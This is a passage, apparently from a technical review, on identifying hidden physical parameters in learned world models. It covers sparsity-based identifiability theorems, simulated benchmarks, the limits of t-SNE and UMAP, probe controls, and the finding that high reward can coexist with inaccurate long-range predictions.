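The method requires no equations of motion. Each function f starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which the data then narrow down. The switches start from an Indian buffet process, a distribution that allows an unlimited number of factors but makes it likely that a few of them account for most of the switches that are on. The data can therefore determine how many factors the model uses. One factor has its weight fixed at 1 and its switches always on, so it represents the average dynamics.

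Without the switches, this model would have the same ambiguity as before, since mixing the weights and adjusting the functions to match leaves every prediction unchanged. With the switches, some mixtures incur a larger penalty, because a mixed factor may have to be on for variables that the original factor did not affect.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested the model on cart-pole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, with the pole's mass and length hidden. They trained it on data from seven settings (the paper lists one of them twice) and ran the inference five times, finding four factors each time. Predictions of the cart's position and the pole's angle used only the average factor, which is correct because these depend on the current velocities and not on mass or length. A second factor affected both the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity, and rose with both mass and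 length. A third affected only the cart's velocity and rose with mass but not length. The fourth was the least consistent between runs and tended to be higher at extreme lengths, perhaps to correct for nonlinear effects.

The model needed three varying factors for two physical parameters because the equations of cart-pole contain the product of mass and length as well as mass alone, and an additive model needs a separate factor for each. The factors therefore correspond more to terms in the equations than to physical causes, but they still improved prediction. The model was tested on 25 combinations of mass and length, with 50 data points from each to estimate the weights. Compared with a model that pooled the data from all settings, its mean squared error was about a third as large for changes in the cart's velocity and about a sixth as large for the pole's angular velocity.

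In the acrobot task, an agent swings up a double pendulum by applying torque at the joint between its two segments, whose masses are hidden. After training on eight combinations of masses, the agent reached near-optimal performance by its fifth episode in a new setting, while an agent that started from an averaged model took 15 episodes. This shows that the weights are quick to estimate and useful for control. The paper does not analyse the acrobot's factors, so it is unclear whether the weights separated the two masses.

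### Known equations and matched runs

Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024), in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, set out how much one can recover with different amounts of prior knowledge. If the equations of motion are known and only the parameters are missing, the task is ordinary fitting. The method searches for the values θ̂ that minimise

‖F(θ̂) − x‖²

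where x is the recorded trajectory and F(θ̂) is the trajectory that the equations produce. If different parameter values always give different trajectories, only the true values bring this error to zero. The cart's k and m fail this condition, but their ratio satisfies it. Yao and colleagues fitted 63 known systems and cart-pole with 100 random sets of parameters each. The root-mean-square error was, for example, 0.00006 for a frictionless pendulum and 0.07 for a model of two competing species.

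If the equations are unknown, Yao and colleagues conclude from the impossibility theorem that the parameters are in general not identifiable. Pairs of trajectories that share some parameters but not others can make up for part of the missing knowledge. For such a pair, x and x̃, the training loss is

‖g(x)_S − g(x̃)_S‖² + ‖F̂(g(x)) − x‖² + ‖F̂(g(x̃)) − x̃‖²

The encoder g turns a whole trajectory into a vector, S is the block of coordinates reserved for the shared parameters, and F̂ is a learned solver that reconstructs the trajectory. The first term makes the two vectors agree on S, and the other terms prevent the encoder from achieving this by discarding information. When the objective is minimized, S contains all the information about the shared parameters and none about the others, though the shared parameters may still be mixed with each other.

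If each pair shares exactly one parameter, this is enough to isolate it. For example, pairs of flights with the same package at different temperatures would give a payload coordinate. This requires knowing which flights carried the same package, but not what it weighed. Pairing two halves of the same flight is not a substitute, because they share all their hidden parameters and the block would contain the whole mixture.

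Yao and colleagues call their system a mechanistic identifier because its solver builds explicit differential equations whose coefficients depend on the encoder's output. They tested it on 9,024 trajectories from a global wind simulator run with two values of a parameter called layer thickness. Each training example combined three trajectories, two sharing the layer thickness and two sharing a location. A classifier could predict the layer thickness almost perfectly from the block of the encoder's output reserved for it, but not from the other blocks. Accuracy was about 60 percent in every block for two baselines, one that used matched trajectories with an ordinary decoder and one that used the equation solver without matched trajectories. A version trained with a contrastive loss and no decoder did as well as the full system, so the solver was not essential for separating the parameters,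 although forecasting requires it.

In the test on real sea-surface temperatures, the pairs came from nearby places at the same latitude. A classifier that used the shared block identified the climate zone (tropical, temperate or polar) with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the solver without pairs. This is indirect evidence, since the true latitude-related parameters are unknown. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, states measured without noise and unlimited data.

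### Sparse influence as a source of identifiability

Unsorted logs lack matched runs, so another approach is to assume that each parameter affects only a few things. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) develops this principle for hidden states, such as the positions of objects in an image. The method learns the hidden factors together with a graph of what influences what, and keeps the number of connections small. The theory also predicts which factors will stay mixed when the true graph is not sparse enough to separate them all.

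Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, carried the principle over to parameters that stay constant during a trajectory. Their system follows x' = f(x, θ), where x is the state. A graph has an arrow from a parameter to a state variable if the parameter affects that variable's next value. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- From any given starting state, different parameter values produce different trajectories.
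- The learned model reproduces every trajectory exactly.
- The dynamics are smooth, and a missing arrow means that the parameter has no effect on that variable at any state.
- Trajectories connect all regions of the state space, directly or through a chain of other trajectories.
- The learned graph has no more arrows than the true one.
- The effect of each arrow varies from state to state in a way that the other arrows cannot imitate.

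Under these assumptions, a parameter gets its own coordinate if no other parameter influences all of the variables that it influences. In symbols, the criterion for parameter i is

⋂ Pa(a) = {i}, taken over all a in Ch(i)

where Ch(i) is the set of variables that parameter i influences, and Pa(a) is the set of parameters that influence variable a. If every parameter passes, the learned coordinates match the true parameters up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one. A coordinate may therefore run backwards or stretch one end of its scale, but it contains only one parameter.

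The proof compares how the true and learned models respond to small changes. Because both make the same predictions, the chain rule expresses the learned model's sensitivities as the true sensitivities multiplied by a mixing matrix. The last assumption ensures that the terms of this product do not cancel at every state, so the learned graph must contain all the true arrows. It is not allowed to contain more, so the two graphs are the same apart from the order of the parameters. This rules out any mixture that would need an extra arrow.

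A small example shows which mixtures survive. Suppose an object drifts with an eastward speed x0 and a northward speed x1. At each step it keeps a fraction θ1 of both speeds, and a steady push adds θ0 to the eastward one:

x0' = θ1x0 + θ0

x1' = θ1x1

The graph has three arrows: θ0 affects x0, and θ1 affects both x0 and x1. Replacing θ1 with the mixture θ̂1 = θ0 + θ1 turns the second equation into x1' = (θ̂1 − θ0)x1. The northward speed now depends on both coordinates, which takes a fourth arrow, so the theorem excludes this mixture. Replacing θ0 with θ̂0 = θ0 + θ1 instead gives

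x0' = θ1x0 + θ̂0 − θ1

The eastward speed already depended on both parameters, so the count remains at three. The criterion also gives the same answer. θ1 can be isolated because it alone influences both variables, but θ0 cannot, because θ1 influences every variable that θ0 influences. A run with a high θ̂0 might have a strong push or might keep more of its speed.

The factors that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found in cart-pole have a similar graph. The factor that tracked both mass and length affected both velocities, and the factor that tracked only mass affected one of them. The number of switches therefore doesn't explain why the mass factor was consistently free of length. There must be some other cause, such as the prior distributions or the inference procedure.

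The assumption about connected regions matters for Reale and Russell's drone tests. Baumgartner and colleagues warn against including in the state anything that is constant along a trajectory, such as the colour of a cube, because a learned parameter can then have a different meaning for each colour. A visible air temperature is such a constant. The memory could represent payload differently in hot and cold air, and the prediction function could use the temperature in the state to interpret it. Every prediction in training would still be correct, including the permuted ones, because all the memories of one flight come from the same temperature. But the latent bisimulation metric also combines memories from cold flights with reference states from hot ones, which never happens in training. The embedding improved the drone results, so the effect cannot have been severe there, but making a second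 parameter visible carries this risk.

### Influences that come and go

Many parameters matter only some of the time. One ball's mass affects another ball's motion only when the two collide, but a single graph for the whole system must include every possible collision. That graph may connect every parameter to every variable, in which case the criterion guarantees nothing.

Baumgartner and colleagues therefore allow a separate graph for each region of the state space. The learned coordinates have to be the same in all regions, so a mixture survives only if every region permits it. The criterion becomes

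⋂ Pa_l(a) = {i}, taken over all regions l and all a in Ch_l(i)

Regions where parameter i has no effect are left out. Adding a region can only remove mixtures, and a parameter isolated in one region is isolated everywhere. Several regions together can isolate all the parameters even when no single region does. Each region must have a non-zero size, which excludes an instantaneous collision in continuous time but allows one that lasts a time step in a simulation.

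Drag and mass in Tan and colleagues' PokeWorld could both be estimated from labelled data, but they differ under this criterion. Drag acts alone while the object glides freely, so it can have its own coordinate. Mass never acts without drag, because the object is moving whenever its mass matters, so a coordinate for mass may also partly encode drag.

### Learning the graph with sparse attention

Baumgartner and colleagues implement the theory with an encoder that compresses a trajectory into a vector of parameters and a decoder that predicts the trajectory from this vector and the starting state. The decoder is SPARTAN, a transformer with a switch on every connection between its inputs. The switch from input j to input i is on with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are vectors computed from the current state and parameters, and σ maps their dot product to a value between 0 and 1. The graph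 of active connections can therefore change from step to step as the state changes, whereas the switches in the 2013 model depend only on the action.

Information can also travel through several layers, so the method counts paths. If Aˡ is the matrix of switches in layer l and I is the identity matrix, the product of (Aˡ + I) over all layers gives the number of paths between each pair of inputs. Training solves

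minimise the number of paths, subject to total error ≤ a chosen target

where the total error is mostly prediction error. The network first learns to predict accurately, then removes connections for as long as it can stay within the target. An extra penalty keeps the attention values from becoming so extreme that the network can no longer reorganise itself. Without it, a transformer failed to separate the parameters in the collision experiment described below.

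The theorem concerns the smallest graph that allows perfect predictions, which this procedure only approximates. The experimenter chooses the target error, and training may stop at a graph that is sparse but not the sparsest.

### Four simulated systems

Baumgartner and colleagues measured separation with a score called the MCC. The letters usually stand for mean correlation coefficient, but in this version the score averages R² values:

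MCC = (1/I) Σᵢ maxⱼ R²ᵢⱼ

I is the number of true parameters, and R²ᵢⱼ measures how well a small neural network predicts parameter i from learned coordinate j alone. A score of 1 means that each parameter can be read from a single coordinate. A score of 0.5 can mean that the method has not separated the parameters at all. For example, if θ0 and θ1 are independent and spread evenly over the same range, the learned coordinates (θ0 + θ1)/2 and (θ0 − θ1)/2 score 0.5, because each coordinate explains half of the variance of each parameter.

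The team compared SPARTAN with three other decoders: an ordinary network (MLP), a transformer without the sparsity penalty, and VCD, which learns one sparse graph for the whole system. All four decoders used the same encoder within each environment. The team ran every combination with eight random seeds.

| System | Hidden parameters | Graph that satisfies the criterion | Decoders with high scores |
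|---|---|---|---|
| Dual particle | One spring constant, two damping rates | Single graph | SPARTAN, VCD |
| Springs | Six spring constants | Single graph | SPARTAN, VCD |
| Local particle | One spring constant, two damping rates | Regional graphs only | SPARTAN |
| Bounce | Five masses | Regional graphs only | SPARTAN, transformer |

All the decoders predicted the trajectories about equally well, so accuracy does not explain the differences in separation. In the two systems where a single graph is enough, SPARTAN and VCD consistently scored close to 1, while the MLP and the transformer scored lower and more variably. In the springs system, six springs connect four masses in pairs. Three springs act on each mass, but only one connects any given pair, so all six can be isolated even though there are more parameters than objects.

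The local particle is attached to a spring that goes slack near the origin, and damping slows its horizontal and vertical motion at different rates. When the spring is taut, it affects both directions while each damping rate affects only one, so the criterion isolates the spring but not the damping. Only the damping rates affect the motion when the spring is slack. VCD, which uses a single graph, separated the parameters only partly, as the theory predicts, while SPARTAN separated all three.

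In the bounce system, five balls collide with each other and with the walls of a box. VCD did not separate any of the hidden parameters. The plain transformer did well, possibly because attention already tends to concentrate on a few inputs. The balls' radii were proportional to their masses, which makes the task easier. If the balls were all the same size, collisions between them would reveal only the ratios of their masses. Because heavier balls are larger, their centers turn back further from a wall, so each wall bounce also provides information about one ball's mass.

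Baumgartner and colleagues also designed the dual-particle system to satisfy the criterion. A single particle on a spring does not, so they added a second particle with the same damping and no spring. Real logs rarely include a second object like this. The system still violates the assumption about connected regions, because damping slows the free particle but never reverses its direction. As a result, two different values of a learned coordinate can represent the same damping rate, which gives a V-shaped relation. The MCC does not penalise this, because each coordinate value still determines the true damping rate. It would matter when measuring the distance between runs, because two identical systems could end up far apart.

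The team also changed one learned coordinate at a time and generated new trajectories from the same starting state. With SPARTAN on the dual particle, changing one coordinate weakened the spring and left the free particle's path unchanged, while changing the other two altered horizontal and vertical damping. With the MLP, changing a coordinate affected the whole system in ways that were hard to interpret.

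These tests support the criterion well, but all four systems are small simulations with exact states and no random disturbances. Their parameters also affect clearly different parts of the state. Sparsity may help much less with a drone, whose payload and motor strength both affect its acceleration in every direction.

### The unknown number of parameters

Baumgartner and colleagues assume the number of parameters is known in advance, and suggest choosing it by comparing models of different sizes. With too few coordinates, the model has to discard or merge information, which should increase its prediction error. Too many coordinates violate the theorem's assumptions, and the extra ones can duplicate or divide up the others. Physical quantities without separate effects on the trajectories have to be combined before they are counted, so the right number for the original cart is one, the ratio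 k/m.

The 2013 model infers the number of hidden factors from data, but that number depends on the form of the model. It finds three varying factors for cart-pole, while an encoder with a flexible decoder could represent the same system with two coordinates, mass and length.

In *Meta-iLaD*, Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026) show in theory that the hidden environment variable, its number of dimensions, the underlying state and the dynamics are all identifiable. The method uses a few example trajectories from each environment instead of a label. An encoder processes each example and averages the results to get a mean and a variance for every component of the environment variable. The model then has to generate a different trajectory from the same environment.

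This requires knowing which trajectories belong together. Several windows cut from one recorded run could serve as the examples, provided the parameters stay constant throughout the run. The theory also assumes that the components are independent and Gaussian given the examples, and that the dynamics are deterministic. The system has no actions, so the result does not directly apply to a reinforcement-learning agent.

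### What changes when an agent acts

Baumgartner and colleagues likewise restrict their theorem to systems without outside influence. An agent and its environment form such a system when the policy depends only on the present state, since together they follow a fixed rule, but not when the policy has a memory. If a policy with a memory adapts to the payload and the log omits its actions, the payload also appears to influence everything those actions affect. The graph becomes denser, and parameters that were separable may no longer be. Recording the actions and giving them to the model as inputs removes the extra arrows.

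Actions can also make separation easier by switching influences on and off. Suppose the cart loses a fraction b of its speed at each step, so that with r = k/m

v' = v + 0.1ru − bv

Both parameters affect the only state variable, so a single graph isolates neither. If the command u counts as part of the state, the regional criterion can be applied informally. When u = 0, only b matters, so steps without a command isolate b. The ratio r can still be confused with b, because friction acts whenever the motor moves the cart. If the friction came only from a rough patch covering half the track, driving on the smooth half would isolate r as well. Sontakke and colleagues' robot, which learned to lift blocks and to push them gently, was in effect searching for actions that isolate a parameter. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest using their criterion to decide which data to collect.

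An agent can also move between regions of state space that a passive system could never connect. A planet orbiting clockwise will not reverse direction, so a model may represent the sun's mass differently for each direction. A spacecraft with thrusters can reverse its orbit, which forces the model to use one representation for both.

Some formal results include actions, but they concern hidden states, not constant parameters. In Lachapelle and colleagues' theory, an action that affects only a few hidden factors helps to separate them, even if nobody knows in advance which factors it affects. *IADD-TR* (2026) proves that hidden parts of the state are identifiable up to their order and a rescaling of each coordinate, provided that different states and actions change the distribution of the hidden factors in sufficiently diverse ways. Actions cannot change a parameter that stays constant during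 a run; they can only change how visibly it affects the next state. These theorems would therefore need to be adapted to cover a parameter such as a drone's payload.

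## Testing whether a parameter has been recovered

To check whether a representation contains a hidden parameter, researchers need runs for which they know the parameter's true value, and simulators can provide them. Reale and Russell used simulators for all four of their parameters. They withheld the true values during training, then released a few to see how much a small number of labels would help.

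### Estimating a parameter from 30 labelled runs

In the mountain car environment, each run has gravity at 75, 100 or 125 percent of normal, and the car can accelerate left, coast or accelerate right. In the pusher environment, a two-jointed arm pushes a ball towards a target, with joint torque at 50, 75 or 100 percent of normal. In the drone environment, a drone flies to a location to collect data. Its payload mass and the air temperature each vary over a continuous range, and only one of them is hidden at a time.

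For each application, Reale and Russell generated 5,000 unlabelled trajectories and used them to train the embedding and two world models, one with the ordinary loss and one with the permuted-memory loss. They then collected 30 labelled trajectories and another 100 for testing. A k-nearest-neighbours method predicted the parameter from the labels of the most similar trajectories, choosing one of three values for the mountain car and pusher and estimating a number for the drone. Because the memory changes at every step, they repeated the prediction throughout each trajectory and plotted accuracy or error against time.

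Time-invariant memory gave better estimates than ordinary memory for all four parameters, and it reached its best accuracy sooner. The embedding improved the estimates further, marginally on the mountain car and substantially on the pusher and drone. Reale and Russell attribute this difference to the larger number of state variables in the pusher and drone. Their explanation is plausible, but the environments differ in other ways, and no experiment varied only the number of state variables. The marginal gain on the mountain car is also hard to distinguish from chance, because with 100 test runs, an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

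These results show that a few labels are enough to predict the parameter from the features. That would help someone who has thousands of flight logs but can find out the payload for only 30 of them. The results are weaker evidence that distances between features reflect differences in the parameter. For the mountain car and pusher, runs with the same value only have to lie near one another, and the distance between the three groups doesn't matter. Even for the continuous payload, the order of the runs matters more than their spacing. If 30 labels fall at random over the range, the nearest one is on average only 1.7 percent of the range away from a test run's true value, so stretching part of the scale would hardly change the predictions.

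### What the two-dimensional maps show

The features have too many dimensions to plot directly, so Reale and Russell reduced them to two, using t-SNE for the pusher and a similar method called UMAP for the drone. The pusher maps show each run after 5, 10 and 15 steps, with a different symbol for each torque. With ordinary memory, the symbols look randomly mixed. With time-invariant memory, they form partly overlapping groups, and with the embedding, the three groups are easy to separate by step 15. In the drone maps, runs with similar payloads or temperatures lie near each other, and the payload runs form a single curve, as one would hope for a single continuous parameter.

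The maps support the claim that the features group runs by parameter. They can't show that the distances are right, because t-SNE discards most of the information about distance. It first converts the distances dᵢⱼ between points into weights that describe how strongly each point j counts as a neighbour of point i:

P(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

It adjusts σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to reproduce these weights as closely as possible. Doubling every distance doubles every σᵢ and leaves the weights unchanged. The map can therefore look exactly the same whether the payloads barely affect the drone or affect it greatly.

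Adding a constant to every squared distance also leaves the weights unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this to prove that strongly separated and almost unseparated data can produce identical plots. Suppose runs with the same torque are 1 unit apart and runs with different torques are 3 units apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76, but t-SNE still draws the same clusters. This construction can require nearly as many dimensions as there are points, so it is less of a concern for short feature vectors. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. In its experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters, which could hide a single flight with a very unusual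 payload.

UMAP has related problems, and repeating it doesn't reliably expose them. Nylund, Correll and Padilla ran it up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026). On one dataset, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. On another, drawn from a single Gaussian distribution, every run produced almost the same map, with the same false dense patches. They suggest adding a little noise to the data, or leaving out some points, before each run.

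*EmbedOR* (2025) found that t-SNE, and especially UMAP, broke a continuous path in data from human brain cells into fragments. If UMAP tends to break curves, the unbroken curve in the payload map, with the payloads in order, is fair evidence that the features change smoothly with mass. Distance along the curve still doesn't measure how much behaviour differs. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) gives a similar warning about the positions and sizes of clusters in such maps.

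### Comparing distances directly

A more direct test is to correlate the learned distances with the distances they should match. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, tested agents that had to reach the centre of a three-by-three grid. Each observation included an irrelevant feature with five possible values, so five observations described each situation. The team calculated the true bisimulation metric and correlated it with the distances between the network's internal vectors. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.11 after ordinary training and 0.98 after training with an extra loss that pushed the distances towards the metric, though it never reached the ideal value of 1.

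Their work concerned observable states, and applying the test to hidden parameters requires a choice of target. Using the difference in the parameter as the target can give a correct embedding a low score. For carts of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms with k = 1, the correct latent bisimulation distances are 0.05 (1 to 2), 0.025 (2 to 4) and 0.075 (1 to 4). The corresponding differences in mass are 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, and their correlation with the correct distances is only 0.5. A better target is the true difference in behaviour, which has a correlation of 1 with those distances. A simulator can provide this target by starting both carts from the same reference states with the same commands.

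A high correlation isn't quite enough, because adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change it. The distance between runs from the same setting must also be close to zero. Reale and Russell had the simulators needed for both checks but do not report either, so their evidence that distance tracks behaviour is indirect.

### Probes

Probes test a different property, which is whether a simple model can extract the parameter's value from the representation. Because a probe trains on labels, it may learn the task itself instead of finding information that was already organised in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for this in language research. They trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of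 interpretability research, gives the resulting score:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A control for recorded runs needs to shuffle the labels between whole trajectories, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does, so that every step of a run has the same label, as it would with a real hidden parameter. If steps from one run appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score well by recognising the run. The control probe will then score well too, which exposes the problem. In *Refit the Probe*, the control probes stayed at chance (about 50 percent on a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even), while the real probes reached at least 99.97 percent.

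*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also applies the same probes to random vectors, which should give low scores, and compares a linear probe with a small neural network. If only the network does well, the representation encodes the parameter nonlinearly across several coordinates. Scores for single coordinates, such as the mean correlation coefficient, test whether each parameter has its own coordinate.

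Even a selective probe doesn't show that the world model uses the parameter. In PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues found that drag was easy to decode from a model, though the model's forecasts shifted in the wrong direction when drag changed.

### Changing the memory

Intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent world model on two objects that move and collide. They changed its 192-number memory once to give one object a different velocity, then let the model predict 12 more steps without new observations. They compared these predictions with a simulation in which the object had that velocity.

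Changing the memory along only four directions was enough to produce the intended path. Leaving the memory alone, making a random change of the same size, or making a change meant for the other object or another time did not produce it. After fixing the procedure, Liu and Chen repeated it on three newly trained models, and two passed in full. The third fell short on runs without collisions, where 71 percent of cases passed instead of the required 80 percent. Attempts to change position instead of velocity failed the controls, so an improved forecast in those cases was not evidence of a targeted change.

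Velocity isn't a hidden parameter, but the same design would work for the cart's mass. If the memory from a run with a 2-kilogram cart replaces the memory from a run with a 1-kilogram cart, the predicted response to a full command should halve, while predictions for coasting should stay the same. Reale and Russell's distance already involves swapping memories this way, but it compares the model's predictions only with each other. A large distance therefore shows that the model uses the difference between two memories, but not that it uses the difference correctly.

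### Controls for an auditor

An auditor also needs to know what the method produces on runs with no hidden variation, which are the simplest control. The distances between these runs will not be exactly zero, because each memory holds only an estimate. For carts with k = 1 and the random disturbances assumed earlier, the most precise unbiased estimates for two runs of the same cart would still be about 0.002 apart on average after 100 full-strength commands. The real difference between carts of 1 and 2 kilograms is 0.05. With commands a tenth as strong, the estimates for the same cart would be about 0.023 apart, almost half of the real difference. A t-SNE map would not reveal this, because it ignores scale and spreads out the points either way. Reale and Russell do not report a test on data without hidden variation.

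They also do not report a test with a changed policy. Their training data came from a random policy, whereas a deployed drone would follow a trained one, perhaps a different one for each load. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, build on a formula that separates the two sources of information in a learned representation Z:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

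X is the recorded data, X_b contains the states and actions, and X_t contains the next states and rewards. The term with X_t measures information about how the environment responds. The last term measures information about where the system went and what it did, which depends partly on the policy. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) warns that encoders tend to overfit to the policy when each task's data come from a specific policy. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem and trains its encoder to remove information about the policy.

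An auditor could fly the same payload under two policies, and two payloads under the same policy. If the runs differ as much when the policy changes as when the payload changes, the distance between runs is not a reliable measure of the payload's effect.

Another control is to test on parameter values that were absent from training. The mountain car and pusher experiments used the same three values in training and testing. The drone experiment used new payloads and temperatures within the continuous training range, which tests interpolation. Röder and colleagues tested values of gravity and string length outside the training range, but Reale and Russell report no such test.

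*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a world model on new combinations of familiar rules, such as rotating the direction of each movement command and making the agent bounce off obstacles. With its weights fixed, the model receives up to 256 sample transitions from an environment and predicts the outcomes of other actions there. The study measured the benefit of the samples by comparing the model's accuracy with and without them. In two simulated worlds, this benefit was 34.5 and 75.7 percentage points larger with the largest training budget than with the smallest, so the models had learned more than a list of training environments.

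Yan and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on matching actions with their correct outcomes, and that it carried over to samples from a different layout with the same rules. Both checks would work well on recorded drone flights. If an encoder gives the same payload estimate after commands are paired with the wrong motions, it is relying on something other than how the drone responds to commands.

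### Good performance with inaccurate predictions

All of these tests examine the representation or the model's predictions. The most common measure of a reinforcement-learning system is its reward, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show that reward can reveal little about the accuracy of the system's world model. They call a model faithful if its prediction of the next latent vector matches the vector it computes from the real next observation, and if no two different states share a latent vector.

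They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model starts from one observation and predicts H steps ahead, given the recorded actions but no new observations. LRC is the R², in percent, between these predictions and the latent vectors computed from the real observations. The latent vectors would be trivially predictable if the model gave every state the same one, so they also use probes to check whether the vectors contain the physical state.

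Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole on a cart, and move a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained each model four times per task from state variables and four times from images, and measured LRC on 1,000 runs with random actions. The table shows some of the cart-and-pole results. In the last two rows, the model received a single image and the true velocities, which one image cannot show.

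| Model and input | LRC at 10 steps (%) | LRC at 30 steps (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, state variables | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, state variables | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWM, state variables | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward from images as from state variables, although its predictions from images were nearly worthless after 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Its controller tolerates this because it plans only three steps ahead and uses a separately learned estimate of all later reward. Without this estimate and the other parts trained on reward, the planner had to plan 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing up the pendulum or pole. It still earned about 900 with state variables, but with images it earned about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart and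 pole because errors accumulated over the longer forecasts. The arm task needed only one step of planning, so inaccurate long forecasts did little harm.

LeWM shows the opposite mismatch. No part of it is trained on reward, and its 30-step forecasts were accurate but too short for planning the whole swing. Yan and colleagues also found that lower prediction error did not always improve success on navigation tasks.

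The mismatch also appeared in a much larger TD-MPC2 model, which its developers had trained on 30 tasks using state variables. Across those tasks, reward and LRC at 30 steps were uncorrelated (−0.11, p = 0.56), and in several walking tasks reward was near its maximum while LRC was close to zero. Random actions may lead to states that a trained controller rarely visits, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the three-task analysis on runs from each model's own controller. LRC was equal or lower in every case except LeWM trained on images of the arm, where it settled near 70 percent instead of collapsing.

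They traced part of the problem to velocity. In most conditions, probes recovered positions with errors 0 to 7 percent as large as those of a control trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22 percent of the control's and were larger for models trained on images. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's LRC at 10 steps from 29.6 to 80.8 percent when it received three images, but lowered DreamerV3's from 63.8 to 37.9 percent. In another experiment, they passed the state variables through reversible transformations that kept all the information but made it harder to untangle. LeWM solved the cart-and-pole task with zero or one layer of transformation, but failed with two or three.

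A final experiment shows why one test cannot replace another. The researchers planned with an otherwise perfect simulator, adding noise to either its dynamics or its encoder. Noise in the dynamics lowered reward and LRC, but a nonlinear probe still recovered the state perfectly. Noise in the encoder made LRC collapse, while probe scores remained high and reward could stay high too.

The abstract's claim that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is stronger than these results support. LeWM with state variables comes very close to doing so on the cart and pole, with an LRC of 99.9 percent and a successful swing-up. The three main tasks are also simple and deterministic, and none has a hidden parameter that changes between runs. Reale and Russell's method is less vulnerable to the failures found with images, because it uses recorded state variables and computes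 its distance from one-step predictions. The risk is greater for imagined rollouts, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next.

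## Turning learned features into explanations

The feature space contains only points and distances, even when tests with labels show that the features follow a hidden parameter. Suppose the embedding places the drone's second flight far from its first. Before concluding that the drone is carrying more weight, someone has to find out which parts of its behaviour changed and in which direction, and then what could have caused the change. To help identify what changed, Reale and Russell rank the state variables by how much the hidden parameter affects them and plot imagined rollouts. For the same purpose, Röder and colleagues change one coordinate of the learned vector and observe how the forecast changes.

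### Which state variables the parameter affects

Reale and Russell compare two world models. One has a recurrent memory, so it can infer the payload from the flight so far. The other predicts the next state from the current state and action alone. If the payload matters for a state variable, the memory should reduce the error in predicting it. For each variable, the ratio

error without memory / error with memory

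is 1 if memory makes no difference and rises as memory becomes more useful. (The paper's text describes a ratio of accuracies with the recurrent model on top, while its tables have the heading "Error Ratio". Only the reading given here fits both the numbers and the conclusions.)

| State variable | Payload hidden | Temperature hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Position, x | 2.42 | 1.52 |
| Position, y | 2.36 | 1.51 |
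| Position, vertical | 4.82 | 2.71 |
| Roll | 1.72 | 1.17 |
| Pitch | 2.16 | 1.20 |
| Yaw | 1.78 | 1.27 |
| Velocity, x | 2.46 | 1.59 |
| Velocity, y | 2.39 | 1.60 |
| Velocity, vertical | 5.25 | 2.70 |
| Roll rate | 1.71 | 1.02 |
| Pitch rate | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| Yaw rate | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| Battery level | 0.98 | 8.26 |

The differences between the two columns make physical sense. A hidden payload mostly affects vertical motion and leaves the battery forecast unchanged, while a hidden temperature mostly affects the battery. An engineer who saw only the second column would probably suspect a cause that acts on the battery.

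Two of Reale and Russell's interpretations go further than the numbers support. They write that payload most affects vertical velocity and pitch, but pitch ranks seventh of the 13 variables, behind all three positions and all three velocities. They also conclude, from plots of imagined rollouts, that temperature hardly affects the drone apart from its battery. Yet for temperature, the errors in vertical position and velocity are 2.7 times as large without memory, while the ratio for pitch, which they count among payload's biggest effects, is only 2.16.

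Both statements about temperature can be true, because the ratio measures an effect relative to the error that remains when the model knows the parameter, not the effect's absolute size. In an equal mix of 1-kilogram and 2-kilogram carts, with k = 1 and full commands, one step changes the lighter carts' velocity by 0.1 metres per second and the heavier carts' by 0.05, so the best prediction without memory is halfway between. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second, the ratio is about 1.7. If the disturbances are half as large, the ratio is about 3.1, although the effect of mass is unchanged. A variable that the simulator computes with little noise, as battery charge may be, can therefore have a high ratio even if the parameter barely changes it.

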